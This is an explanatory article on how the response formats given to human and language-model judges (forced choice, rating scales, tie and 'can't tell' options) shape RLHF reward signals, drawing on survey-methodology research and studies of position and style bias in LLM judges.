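# How forced choices, rating scales, ties and abstention shape AI feedback

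## From a judge's answer to a training signal

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on judgments of their outputs. A judge reads one or more answers to a question and reports how good they are, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. The best-known such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which suits qualities that nobody has managed to express as a formula, such as whether a story is engaging. Public leaderboards use similar judgments to rank finished systems. In each case, the judge replies in a format the developer chose beforehand, such as picking one of two answers, grading from 1 to 5, declaring a tie or declining to judge. The format limits what the judge can report, and therefore what the model can learn.

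### The path from judge to model

The judge is often a person. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from NVIDIA for which more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared some 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model can do the same job at far lower cost. The developer gives it instructions, the question and the answers, then takes the verdict from its reply. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and machine judgments behind the newest models is unknown, though the leading companies still treat human judgments as a competitive asset.

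Training needs more judgments than people can supply, so developers use the judgments they have to train a reward model, which can give any new answer a numerical score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having people judge all of it would be too expensive. They collected human judgments on a small sample, trained a reward model on them, and from then on used its scores in place of human judgments.

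In chatbot training, a language model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to a prompt, and the judge chooses one of the options on the screen. The developer then turns that choice into a label, which involves several decisions. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three verdicts closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. The reward model learns from the labels. Finally, the policy (the model being trained) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In many current methods, an answer's score is compared with those of other answers sampled for the same prompt.

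Training can also skip the reward model. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the policy generates eight answers to each query, a prompted language model judges them against a list of criteria, and its verdicts supply the reward directly. The judge's format therefore affects the policy directly, and if two answers get the same score, training does not favour either over the other.

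### One pair of answers, five formats

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A says, "Ten minutes, then put it in cold water." Answer B gives separate times for a runny, a soft and a firm yolk, and adds a paragraph on peeling that the user didn't ask for. A judge thinks both answers are good, but finds B a little more useful.

| Format | What the judge may answer | This judge's reply | What the data then hold |
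|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | B | B beats A |
| Rating | A grade from 1 to 5 for each answer separately | A: 4, B: 4 | Two equal grades, no order |
| Graded comparison | A or B, and by how much | B, slightly | B beats A, by the smallest step |
| Tie allowed | A, B or "equally good" | B, or a tie if the gap seems too small to matter | A win or a tie |
| Abstention allowed | A, B or "cannot judge" | B | B beats A |

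In the rating row, the judge did have a preference, but the scale was too coarse to record it. This happens often. The HelpSteer2 judges both rated and compared the same answers, and Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness grades were equal. But a rating gives some information about an answer on its own, which a comparison never does, since the winner may be the less bad of two bad answers.

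Real interfaces mix these formats. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, workers chatted with a model and chose which of two replies to continue with. They marked the choice on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Lambert notes that the study, like others, then discarded the strength of each preference and trained the reward model only on which reply was preferred. The five-point scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a midpoint, labeled "about the same". Language-model judges often get a tie option too. One widely copied prompt asks for one letter if the first assistant is better, another if the second is, and a third for a tie.

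Both HelpSteer datasets let the judge mark that neither response is valid. The HelpSteer2 guidelines give the example of a user who asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco; one answer gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, and both are wrong. Although this option resembles abstention, a judge who chooses it has evaluated both answers. Abstention means declining to judge because the evidence or the criterion does not permit a judgment.

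### Four states behind one label

A forced choice produces a record of the form "B beats A". The judge may have been in any of four states when making that choice.

In the simplest case, the judge clearly prefers one answer. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, and answer A is Sydney while answer B is Canberra, the judge picks B and the label is correct.

A judge is indifferent when they consider the two answers equally good. In the study behind *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a toolkit for simulating human feedback, some pairs differed only in punctuation or by a tiny edit. The judges had no tie option, so they were instructed to call one answer slightly better.

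Two answers are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equal either. For example, a user might ask how vaccines work without indicating who they are, and one answer would suit a child of ten while the other would suit a medical student. A small improvement distinguishes incomparability from indifference. Fixing a misplaced comma in one of two otherwise equal answers makes it the better one, but fixing a comma in the child's version brings the judge no closer to a verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why judges disagree, lists among the causes answers for readers with different expertise and answers that take an ambiguous prompt in different but valid ways. This is evidence of disagreement between judges, some of whom may have held firm but opposite preferences. Still, one would expect a single judge to find no ranking for pairs like these.

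In the last state, the judge doesn't know which answer is better. For example, two answers give different doses of a medicine, and the judge has no way to look up the right one. One answer may well be better, and more evidence would settle the question, whereas the vaccine case needs a sharper criterion.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) give some reason to think that the difference between the last two matters in practice. They gave four language models lists of stated preferences and questions that the lists could not answer. The models did best when an item was plainly missing from the list, and worst when nothing was missing and they had to work out that the preferences implied no ranking of two items. Missing evidence seems to be easier for them to notice than complete evidence that doesn't settle the order.

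Standard practice treats all four states as if they were the first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind this practice: that each judge has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the judgments recovers the true signal when judges differ. Critics have mostly attacked the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a plainly good and a plainly bad answer, probably rest on stable preferences. In the remaining comparisons, a forced choice can yield a manufactured preference, meaning a recorded preference that the judge did not hold and that the format produced.

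The size of the remainder depends on the pairs. In a small human check in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), judges who could mark two answers as equally good did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. A forced choice would have recorded a winner in all 39. Even a format that records degrees of preference can combine near-indifference with not knowing. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, describes a forced choice followed by a question about strength, where the lowest option is "negligibly better / unsure". On pairs given that rating, Meta's reward models matched the human choice only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. On pairs where judges called one answer "significantly better", each model's agreement in its own domain was between 81% and 94%.

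### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from wins and losses to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a judge picks A over B, rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability. If rA = 2 and rB = 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that A wins 73 times in 100. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5. Chess players' Elo ratings work on the same principle.

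Training uses the formula in reverse, working from labels to scores. The scores start out more or less arbitrary. Each label then pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite result. In the example, the model gave A a 0.73 chance of winning, so a recorded win for A pushes the scores with a force of 0.27, and a recorded win for B pushes them with a force of 0.73. If two answers are equally good and have equal scores, a forced choice still names a winner, and that label pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.5. When judges pick at random in such cases, the pushes tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, and the main loss is wasted data. When judges favour, say, the longer answer or the one on the left, the pushes add up and the reward model learns that bias.

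The formula does not allow for ties, because the probabilities of the two wins sum to one. A value of 0.5 predicts that half of all judgments will go to A and half to B, not that judges will report the answers as equal. (Statisticians have extended the model to ties.) Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) reconstruct the assumptions behind the formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. On their account, every answer has a fixed true value, each judge adds a personal error to it, and the judge picks the answer with the larger sum. The errors follow a continuous bell-shaped curve, so two sums practically never coincide, and every judge in the model has a strict preference. The model also excludes incomparable answers, since any two numbers can be ordered. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that real judgments also break the assumptions when preferences are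 circular or when different judges want different things.

Leaderboards use the same formula, but with far more comparisons for each item being scored. Sun and colleagues cite one that compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a given answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once. A doubtful label on that pair cannot average out over repeated comparisons, so the reward model can correct it only by generalising from similar pairs.

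### A tie button and a "can't tell" button

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues let judges answer without picking a winner. The judges, mostly contractors, watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game controlled by the system in training. They typically answered within three to five seconds, using the left or right arrow key to pick a clip, the up key for "tie" and the down key for "can't tell".

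The database stored each usable answer as the two clips and two weights that sum to one. A preferred clip received the whole weight. A tie gave each clip one half, which makes the training penalty smallest when the two scores are equal, so ties drew the scores together. If a judge answered "can't tell", the pair did not enter the database. Christiano and colleagues remark that ties carry significant information for the reward model as long as they are not too common. To allow for judges' errors, they also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

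The paper calls the discarded pairs "incomparable", but contractors were told to press "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task in which the robot balances a pendulum, they were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tells" where it had swung off the screen. In the second case, the judge can't see enough to know which clip is better. A judge who saw everything but could neither rank the clips nor call them equal had no button for that, and would presumably have pressed "can't tell" too.

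*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that human preference datasets for language models rarely allow ties, because a label of zero seems to provide no useful information about the two answers. Wang and colleagues had a better reason for leaving "equally good" out of HelpSteer2, because they wanted to discourage judges from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. If those differences exist and judges can find them, a forced choice captures information that a tie would have lost, but otherwise it manufactures preferences. Every format should therefore be assessed by what it adds, hides or distorts between the judge's answer and the trained policy.

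## What surveys show about middle and "don't know" options

Pollsters also have to decide, for each question, whether to let people avoid a choice, and survey researchers have argued about this for decades.

Supporters of offering a "don't know" option build on the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on the policies pollsters ask about and answer more or less at random. They argue that the option lets these people avoid guessing, which makes the remaining answers more reliable. The psychologist Jon Krosnick did most to develop the opposing view, which focuses on people who have an opinion or would form one after a moment's thought. Answering properly takes effort, and some respondents do only enough to get to the next question, which Krosnick called satisficing. These respondents may choose "don't know" because it takes the least effort.

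Both sides expect more people to decline to answer when a survey offers that option. They disagree about whether the lost answers were worth having, and the number of people who decline can't resolve that.

### Does a "don't know" option improve the answers?

*The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. Respondents with the least education and those who put little effort into the interview were the most likely to choose "no opinion". People also chose it more often late in the survey and when they answered secretly instead of aloud. Most of this looks like satisficing (giving an acceptable answer without much thought), but people with less schooling may know less about the issue, and a secret answer spares them from admitting it to an interviewer.

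The comparison of answer quality is therefore more informative. Krosnick and colleagues checked whether people gave consistent answers over time and whether answers responded to a deliberate change in the question. Random answers should do badly on both measures, so quality should have dropped if leaving out the "no opinion" option had forced many people to guess, but it didn't. The researchers concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and may keep researchers from recording some meaningful opinions.

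An older study, McClendon and Alwin's *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* (1993), supports the same conclusion. It used two telephone surveys in the Akron, Ohio, area, in which some respondents got questions with a no-opinion filter and others got the same questions without one. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error, so it should rise if a filter removes guesses. McClendon and Alwin found no sign of a rise, and for questions about self-esteem, reliability may even have fallen. Those questions are perhaps not a fair test of the filter, since few people have no view of themselves.

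Many survey organisations took Krosnick's advice and stopped offering "don't know" as an option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, re-examined that advice, partly because the 2002 study used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, while most polling now happens online. In late 2022 they asked 4,810 American adults on an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were also offered "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. Those who gave an opinion then reported how sure they were of it, and five factual questions at the end measured political knowledge.

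Respondents without a "don't know" option skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240, while those with the option gave no opinion 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%). The no-opinion share ranged from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax. The survey later repeated three questions with the formats swapped. One respondent, who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax, complained that they had learned nothing about it in the few pages since and that their second answer should count as forced and invalid.

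If judges are like these respondents, they will hardly ever skip a pair, even when they are allowed to, so a tool for collecting AI feedback has to list "can't judge" among the answers.

People who were offered a "don't know" option and still gave an opinion were more certain of it than people who weren't offered the option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. One would expect this if unsure people had chosen "don't know" instead of giving an opinion, but satisficing theory gives no particular reason to expect it.

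Among people who gave an opinion, offering a "don't know" option changed the split between support and opposition by only about one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance. But the effect differed greatly between groups. On the estate tax, the least informed respondents (those with at most one factual question right) split almost evenly when they had to choose, but when "don't know" was available, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. On abortion and on an infrastructure bill, the format changed whether the least or the best informed group appeared more supportive, although the best informed group's answers barely changed on any of these questions.

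Elkjær and Wlezien then estimated what share of the forced group would have said "don't know", and what share of those people had guessed. Multiplying the two shares gives the percentage of forced answers that were guesses.

| Respondents | Would have said "don't know" | Of these, guessed | Guesses per 100 forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 37% | About 6 |
| Least informed | 22.5% | 73% | About 16 |
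| Best informed | 10.7% | 4% | Fewer than 1 |

The estimate assumes that everyone who says "don't know" to save effort has a preference, and that these unstated preferences are distributed like the stated ones. If that is roughly right, each side of the dispute is right about some of the respondents. In the whole sample, a "don't know" option would remove about 6 guesses per 100 answers but also lose about 9 real opinions. The option works much better among the least informed, where it would remove 16 guesses and lose 6 real opinions.

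Guesses also make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 judges have a preference between two chatbot answers, and 56 of those 80 (70%) prefer A. The other 20 guess and split evenly, so A gets 66 of the 100 votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in scores that fits the votes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's. The guesses shrink this gap from 0.85 to 0.66, though A still ranks first.

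Guesses are less of a problem when they split evenly, because they cancel out. But on three of the eight policies, the least informed respondents did not move towards an even split, and Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that some of them may have relied on whatever consideration came to mind. Judges of AI outputs who don't know which answer is correct might similarly rely on length or confident phrasing, and those votes would not cancel out.

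The main pattern from surveys seems reasonable to apply to AI feedback, with some caution, because answering a poll on taxes differs from comparing two answers. A forced choice should do little harm where judges know the subject. It should do more harm where generalists compare, for example, two legal arguments, and letting them abstain there may be worth the lost data.

### What a middle answer means

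People choose the midpoint of a scale for different reasons, so offering one may not resolve the dispute, even though it gives neutral people an honest answer and keeps everyone in the data. Suppose three judges each grade a chatbot's answer 3 out of 5. One finds it mediocre throughout. Another is torn because the explanation is superb but contains a serious error. The third doesn't understand the subject and picks the grade that seems safest. The reward model is trained on three identical labels and learns from each that the answer is of middling quality.

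*Middle alternatives revisited* reports a study of how often people choose the middle option because they don't know. In 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 people in Britain and asked each person one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or the risks and benefits of genetically modified food. Each question had a five-point scale with a "neither/nor" midpoint. Interviewers then asked everyone who chose the midpoint what they meant by it.

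Most respondents who chose the middle option meant that they had no opinion: 65% on the Commission, 66% on nanotechnology and 53% on modified food. Only 16%, 13% and 25%, respectively, said they held a middle opinion. The rest chose neither explanation, but most of them indicated in their own words that they didn't know. The researchers deliberately picked obscure topics, so these figures show how bad the problem can get rather than its usual size.

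The wording makes the confusion easy, because someone who has never thought about the Commission is indeed neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it. The researchers also found signs of embarrassment. Among people who said "don't know" about the Commission straight away, 30% described themselves as fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 46% of those who had chosen the midpoint when they meant "don't know". If satisficing were the cause, the less interested respondents would be the ones choosing the midpoint. The researchers' explanation is that people who think they ought to have an opinion use the midpoint to save face.

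To reduce the number of "don't knows" hidden in the midpoint, the researchers also printed "don't know" on the card for a new sample. On the Commission question, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but the midpoint stayed at about 24%, and its share of hidden "don't knows" didn't fall. The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have picked a side. They either chose "don't know" to save effort or would have been guessing. On the modified food question, the new option changed almost nothing. The researchers recommend keeping a midpoint for the minority who are truly neutral, giving it a less ambiguous label, and asking a follow-up question where the budget allows.

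Judges who choose the midpoint because they are torn, by contrast, have strong opinions that the rating doesn't show. In six studies, Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002, *Coping with Ambivalence*) found that removing the neutral option changed how people judged products with both strong good features and strong bad ones. A chatbot answer with a superb explanation and a serious error has the same mix, and without a midpoint its grade may depend on which of the two the judge decides to overlook. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) draw on this work in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* to argue that a middle category cannot replace an explicit option not to answer.

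### Who leaves when people can decline to choose

Market researchers have studied a choice similar to answering "don't know", which is leaving a shop without buying. For *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997), Dhar asked 190 students to imagine buying products such as a laptop or an answering machine. They could buy, collect more information or look elsewhere. When Dhar added a second product about as attractive as the first, the share who put off the purchase rose by 12 percent. It made no significant difference whether the two products differed on two features or on four, so the number of trade-offs apparently did not cause the delay. Dhar's explanation is that people hesitate when neither option has a clear overall advantage.

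Dhar also separates indifference from indecision, where people aren't ready to commit. Either one could lead a judge of AI outputs to decline to choose. The missing pairs would mostly be close ones, so the remaining data would make the judge look more decisive than they were.

A no-choice option also changes how the remaining choices are divided. In 2003, Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* that an option people fall back on when they are unsure, such as a compromise between two extremes, loses disproportionately when they can decline to choose. If such an option had 45% of forced choices, it would have less than 45% of the choices that remain.

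This invented example shows the possible effect on 100 shoppers choosing among three cameras. In each of the last two columns, 20 shoppers choose the new option of not buying, and the percentages are shares of the 80 who buy.

| Camera | Forced choice | Leavers in proportion | Leavers mostly from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 30 | 24 (30%) | 29 (36%) |
| Mid-priced | 45 | 36 (45%) | 27 (34%) |
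| Expensive | 25 | 20 (25%) | 24 (30%) |

In the last column the cheap camera has overtaken the mid-priced one, though nobody switched from one camera to another.

With two chatbot answers, the order is less likely to change, but the scores can move a lot. Suppose a cautious answer beats a bold one by 60 votes to 40 under forced choice. If 18 of the cautious answer's supporters and 2 of the bold one's would have declined to choose given the option, the count becomes 42 to 38, and the Bradley-Terry gap drops from 0.41 to 0.10. Which count is more accurate depends on why those 18 chose the cautious answer. If they had a slight but real preference for it, the forced count is more accurate. If they picked it because it felt safe, the forced choice created much of its lead.

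Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that the mere presence of a no-choice option affects how people decide. If so, a developer who offers judges this option can't recover the forced-choice result by deleting the pairs on which they used it.

### Do language models react to the options as people do?

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys in ways known to shift people's answers. They put the original and changed versions to nine models, including several from the Llama 2 family and two versions of GPT-3.5, and sampled 50 answers to each.

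When a scale with a midpoint also offers "don't know", people without an opinion split between the two, so fewer choose the midpoint. Researchers tested whether models do the same by adding "don't know" to scales that already had a midpoint. The midpoint's share of answers fell in five of the nine models, though never by much more than 4 percentage points. Three models showed no clear change, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo the share rose by about 12 points.

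Another test compared scales with and without a midpoint. When the midpoint is missing, people tend to move to the mild answers on either side. Six of the models did the same, by 12 to 26 points. This may not reflect a humanlike bias, since the mild options are the nearest ones left for answers that would have gone to the midpoint. The models also reacted to things that people ignore, such as spelling mistakes. In the two smaller Llama 2 chat models, spelling mistakes alone moved the share of mild answers by 8 to 16 points, so some of the apparent response to the missing midpoint may have been a response to any change at all.

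People's answers are also easier to shift when they are unsure. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how widely its sampled answers spread over the options. In seven of the nine models, they found no link between uncertainty and how easily the answers shifted.

Another early study suggests caution in reading opinions into any of these answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models a US Census Bureau survey and found that the order and lettering of the options largely determined the replies. When they shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers were close to random.

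Those models are now old, but later work has not found that models reliably answer as people do either. People tend to say yes to yes/no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun rephrased classification tasks as yes/no questions, with almost 38,000 variations, and found that models leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. A correction that works for one model could therefore increase the bias in another.

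Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, mattered more, and then had them choose between actions in dilemmas where such values conflict. One version required the models to pick a side, while the other also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". On the abstract questions, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time, far more than the 15% of "don't knows" in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, though the questions were very different.

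The researchers then ranked each model's values in both settings, leaving out the neutral answers, and measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When neutral answers were available only in the abstract questions, agreement generally rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. This somewhat supports Converse's side of the old dispute, since the abstract choices that dropped out had apparently been adding noise. When the models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few choices were left to base a ranking on.

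The reason the models answered "depends" so often is less clear. They may have had weak preferences, as Mahajan and colleagues suggest. They may also have learned in training to be cautious about moral questions, just as Wachter and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models often avoid political ones. A model that hedges about values in general may behave differently when judging two answers.

The mechanisms behind the human results give little guidance here. People satisfice because thinking is tiring. A language model that judges each pair in a fresh prompt doesn't tire over the batch, and in the main tests by Tjuatja and colleagues every answer was a single token (a word or part of one), so "don't know" took no less work than any other answer. This is less clear for models that reason at length before they answer, since training that penalises long reasoning could encourage quick neutral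 verdicts. Embarrassment in front of an interviewer has no obvious counterpart either, although a model trained on feedback that favours confident answers might avoid "don't know" in much the same situations as an embarrassed person would. Neither Tjuatja and colleagues nor Mahajan and colleagues tested for causes of this kind.

Both mechanisms remain plausible for human judges. Judges paid per comparison have a reason to hurry, and judges hired as experts have a reason not to admit ignorance. Hurried judges might press a "can't judge" button for pairs they could have decided, while those embarrassed to admit ignorance might keep guessing.

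## How a forced choice records preferences the judge does not hold

A judge who has no "can't judge" button, or never presses it, must pick an answer even when neither seems better. Something other than quality then settles the choice. Two extra terms in the Bradley-Terry model show how this happens:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + p + s)))

Here q is how much better the judge finds A than B. The position term p is positive if the judge favours the place where A appears, and it changes sign when the two answers swap places. The style term s is positive if A has more of something the judge likes regardless of quality, such as elaborate phrasing or formatting. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this form to study language-model judges. *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier work, from 1977, that added order effects to models of paired comparison.

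If two answers are equally good, the quality difference q is zero, and only position and style affect the judge's choice. Suppose a judge's bias towards the first answer has a weight of 1 and its preference for elaborate answers has a weight of 0.5.

| Case | q | p | s | Sum | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, A first and more elaborate | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Equal quality, A second and more elaborate | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
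| A much better, but second and plainer | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 92% |

In the last row, both biases work against A, but it still wins 92% of the time. The same biases can therefore decide close pairs but have little effect when one option is clearly better.

To measure such biases in real judges, Xu and colleagues assembled answers from true and false statements and defined an answer's quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added elaborate but empty phrases to some answers and had fifteen language models compare the answers in both orders. In a separate check on pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini always picked the more elaborate answer over the plainer one and the formatted answer over the unformatted one. Obvious padding counted against an answer, so this judge seems to reward the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

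Stronger models showed little style bias, but several kept a position bias. The fitted position terms were 0.95 for GPT-5.1 and 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, which means that the first of two equally good answers in the same style would win about 72% and 80% of the time. Both models still found all five of the best answers in each set of 30, presumably because the differences in quality were clear and the researchers used both orders. (Opus judged only one such set.)

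A judge's position bias can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, with a position term of 0.05. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a term of −2.35, a strong bias towards the second option, when the same model compared summaries of news articles. On 908 pairs, Haiku did not choose the same summary in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times on one. A developer therefore has to measure a model's position bias on the task at hand, rather than look up a figure and subtract it. Grading answers one at a time doesn't fully avoid position bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a grade's place in the list of grades influenced six language-model judges.

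### Reading the verdict of a language model

The formula gives a probability, but a forced choice usually leaves only a letter in the data. The developer can get a verdict from a language model in two ways. One is to let the model write its reply and look for an A or a B in it. The other is to compare the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict belongs, since a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next.

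Suppose a judge gives the token "A" a probability of 0.52 and "B" 0.44, with the remaining 0.04 spread over all other tokens. If the developer always takes the most likely token, the verdict is A on every run, just as it would be for an obvious winner. If the developer samples according to the probabilities, A wins slightly more often than B, but this only shows over repeated runs. A developer who reads the probabilities directly can see the narrow lead in one run, 54% to 46% after rescaling. Neither a single verdict nor the rescaled probabilities keep the remaining 0.04, some of which may belong to words such as "both" or "neither".

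In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared the two readouts on the same pairs of answers, using three small open models. The readouts named the same winner in 96.96% of judgments. Agreement was between 98.3% and 99.3% when the prompt asked directly for the better answer, and between 92.0% and 97.7% when it asked for a grade for each answer and the higher grade determined the winner. High agreement is unsurprising here, because the models wrote their replies by always taking the most likely token. The choice of readout therefore rarely changes the winner, but the letter does not record the margin.

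Xu and colleagues found that the judge's probabilities showed real uncertainty on 43% of pairs, but their main experiments stored one fixed verdict for each order of the two responses. A developer who kept the probabilities could train on "A, 54%" instead of "A".

But a probability near one half can have several causes. The judge may be indifferent, it may be unable to tell which answer is correct, or its position bias may offset a real preference. A probability near one can likewise come from a large position term rather than a strong preference. When a model reasons at length before giving a verdict, the final probabilities may also overstate its certainty, because it has already written down its conclusion. Repeating the whole judgment, including the reasoning, would give a better idea of how firm the verdict is.

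Hossain and colleagues also checked how much probability the models gave to valid verdicts. It fell below one in a thousand in only 6 of 21,510 judgments. Because that threshold is very low, the check rules out broken prompts but doesn't show how often a model would have answered something else if allowed.

### Noise averages out, but bias does not

Random picks between equally good answers cancel out over many judgments, but a constant bias does not. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 80% of the time and answer A is always first, A wins about 80% of the judgments, however many the developer collects.

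Swapping the order fixes this for two equally good answers, because A then wins 80% of the time in one order and 20% in the other, averaging 50%. But when one answer is better, the average understates the gap. Suppose A is better by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so an unbiased judge would pick it 73% of the time. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time would pick A 96% of the time when A is first and 23% when it is second. The average is 60%, and a reward model fitted to it would give a gap of about 0.4 instead of 1.

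*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that averaging over both orders multiplies small quality gaps by about 1 − D², where D is the share of equal pairs on which the first answer wins minus the share on which the second wins. For the judge in the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is about 0.36. On prompts held back from the fit, the rule closely matched the shrinkage observed in 15 judges. Another judge, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs. Averaging removes such a judge's bias toward the first answer but leaves almost no information about quality.

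A developer who records the order of the answers can recover some of the information lost in averaging by fitting the position term along with the scores. On MT-Bench, an older set of test questions for chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that Anthropic's claude-v1 ranked first when the term was left out, but GPT-4 ranked first when it was included, as it did in human votes.

Style bias is harder to remove because an answer keeps its style in either position. For the judges with strong style bias that Xu and colleagues tested, taking a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same share as without the majority vote. More comparisons didn't help either, because the judges kept converging on the wrong set of answers.

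Xu and colleagues prove that the style term, unlike the position term, can't be estimated from ordinary comparisons. If elaborate answers win more often, they may be better, or the judge may like elaboration. Raising the quality of every elaborate answer by 1 and lowering the style effect by 1 leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so more data can't separate the two explanations. In their experiments, 26 times as many comparisons gave no additional information about how much of the effect was quality and how much was style. A correction for style therefore depends on an assumption about how style and quality are related. On human-graded summaries, where longer summaries did tend to be better, correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

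Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, because they are less able to outvote one another's errors. Hossain and colleagues found that language models tend to be wrong on the same pairs. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors. For three strong models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 unrelated judges. These three were still right far more often than the small models on one of the two datasets.

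### How often a judge changes its verdict

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan measured how much a single verdict depends on chance. The study used 29 questions from ten categories, such as coding, writing and ethics, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times. They also graded each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10.

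Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs on a pair that didn't give the most common verdict for that pair. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the flips were concentrated in some of the questions. About half of the questions had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other half averaged 23.6%. Verdicts on coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be less stable than verdicts on factual ones.

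The two answers to a question received similar grades when graded separately, with an average gap of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forced choice produces a winner even when the difference between the answers is weak or nonexistent.

That conclusion needs qualification because the study didn't use a forced choice. Both versions of its prompt asked for "A, B, or tie". One question had a flip rate of 56%, which would be impossible with two options because the more common verdict would occur in at least half of the runs. The most common verdict on that question was a tie, with 44% of the runs. The study therefore shows that verdicts can be unstable even when a judge may declare a tie, though that option is of little use if the judge seldom chooses it. It doesn't show how much instability removing the option would add.

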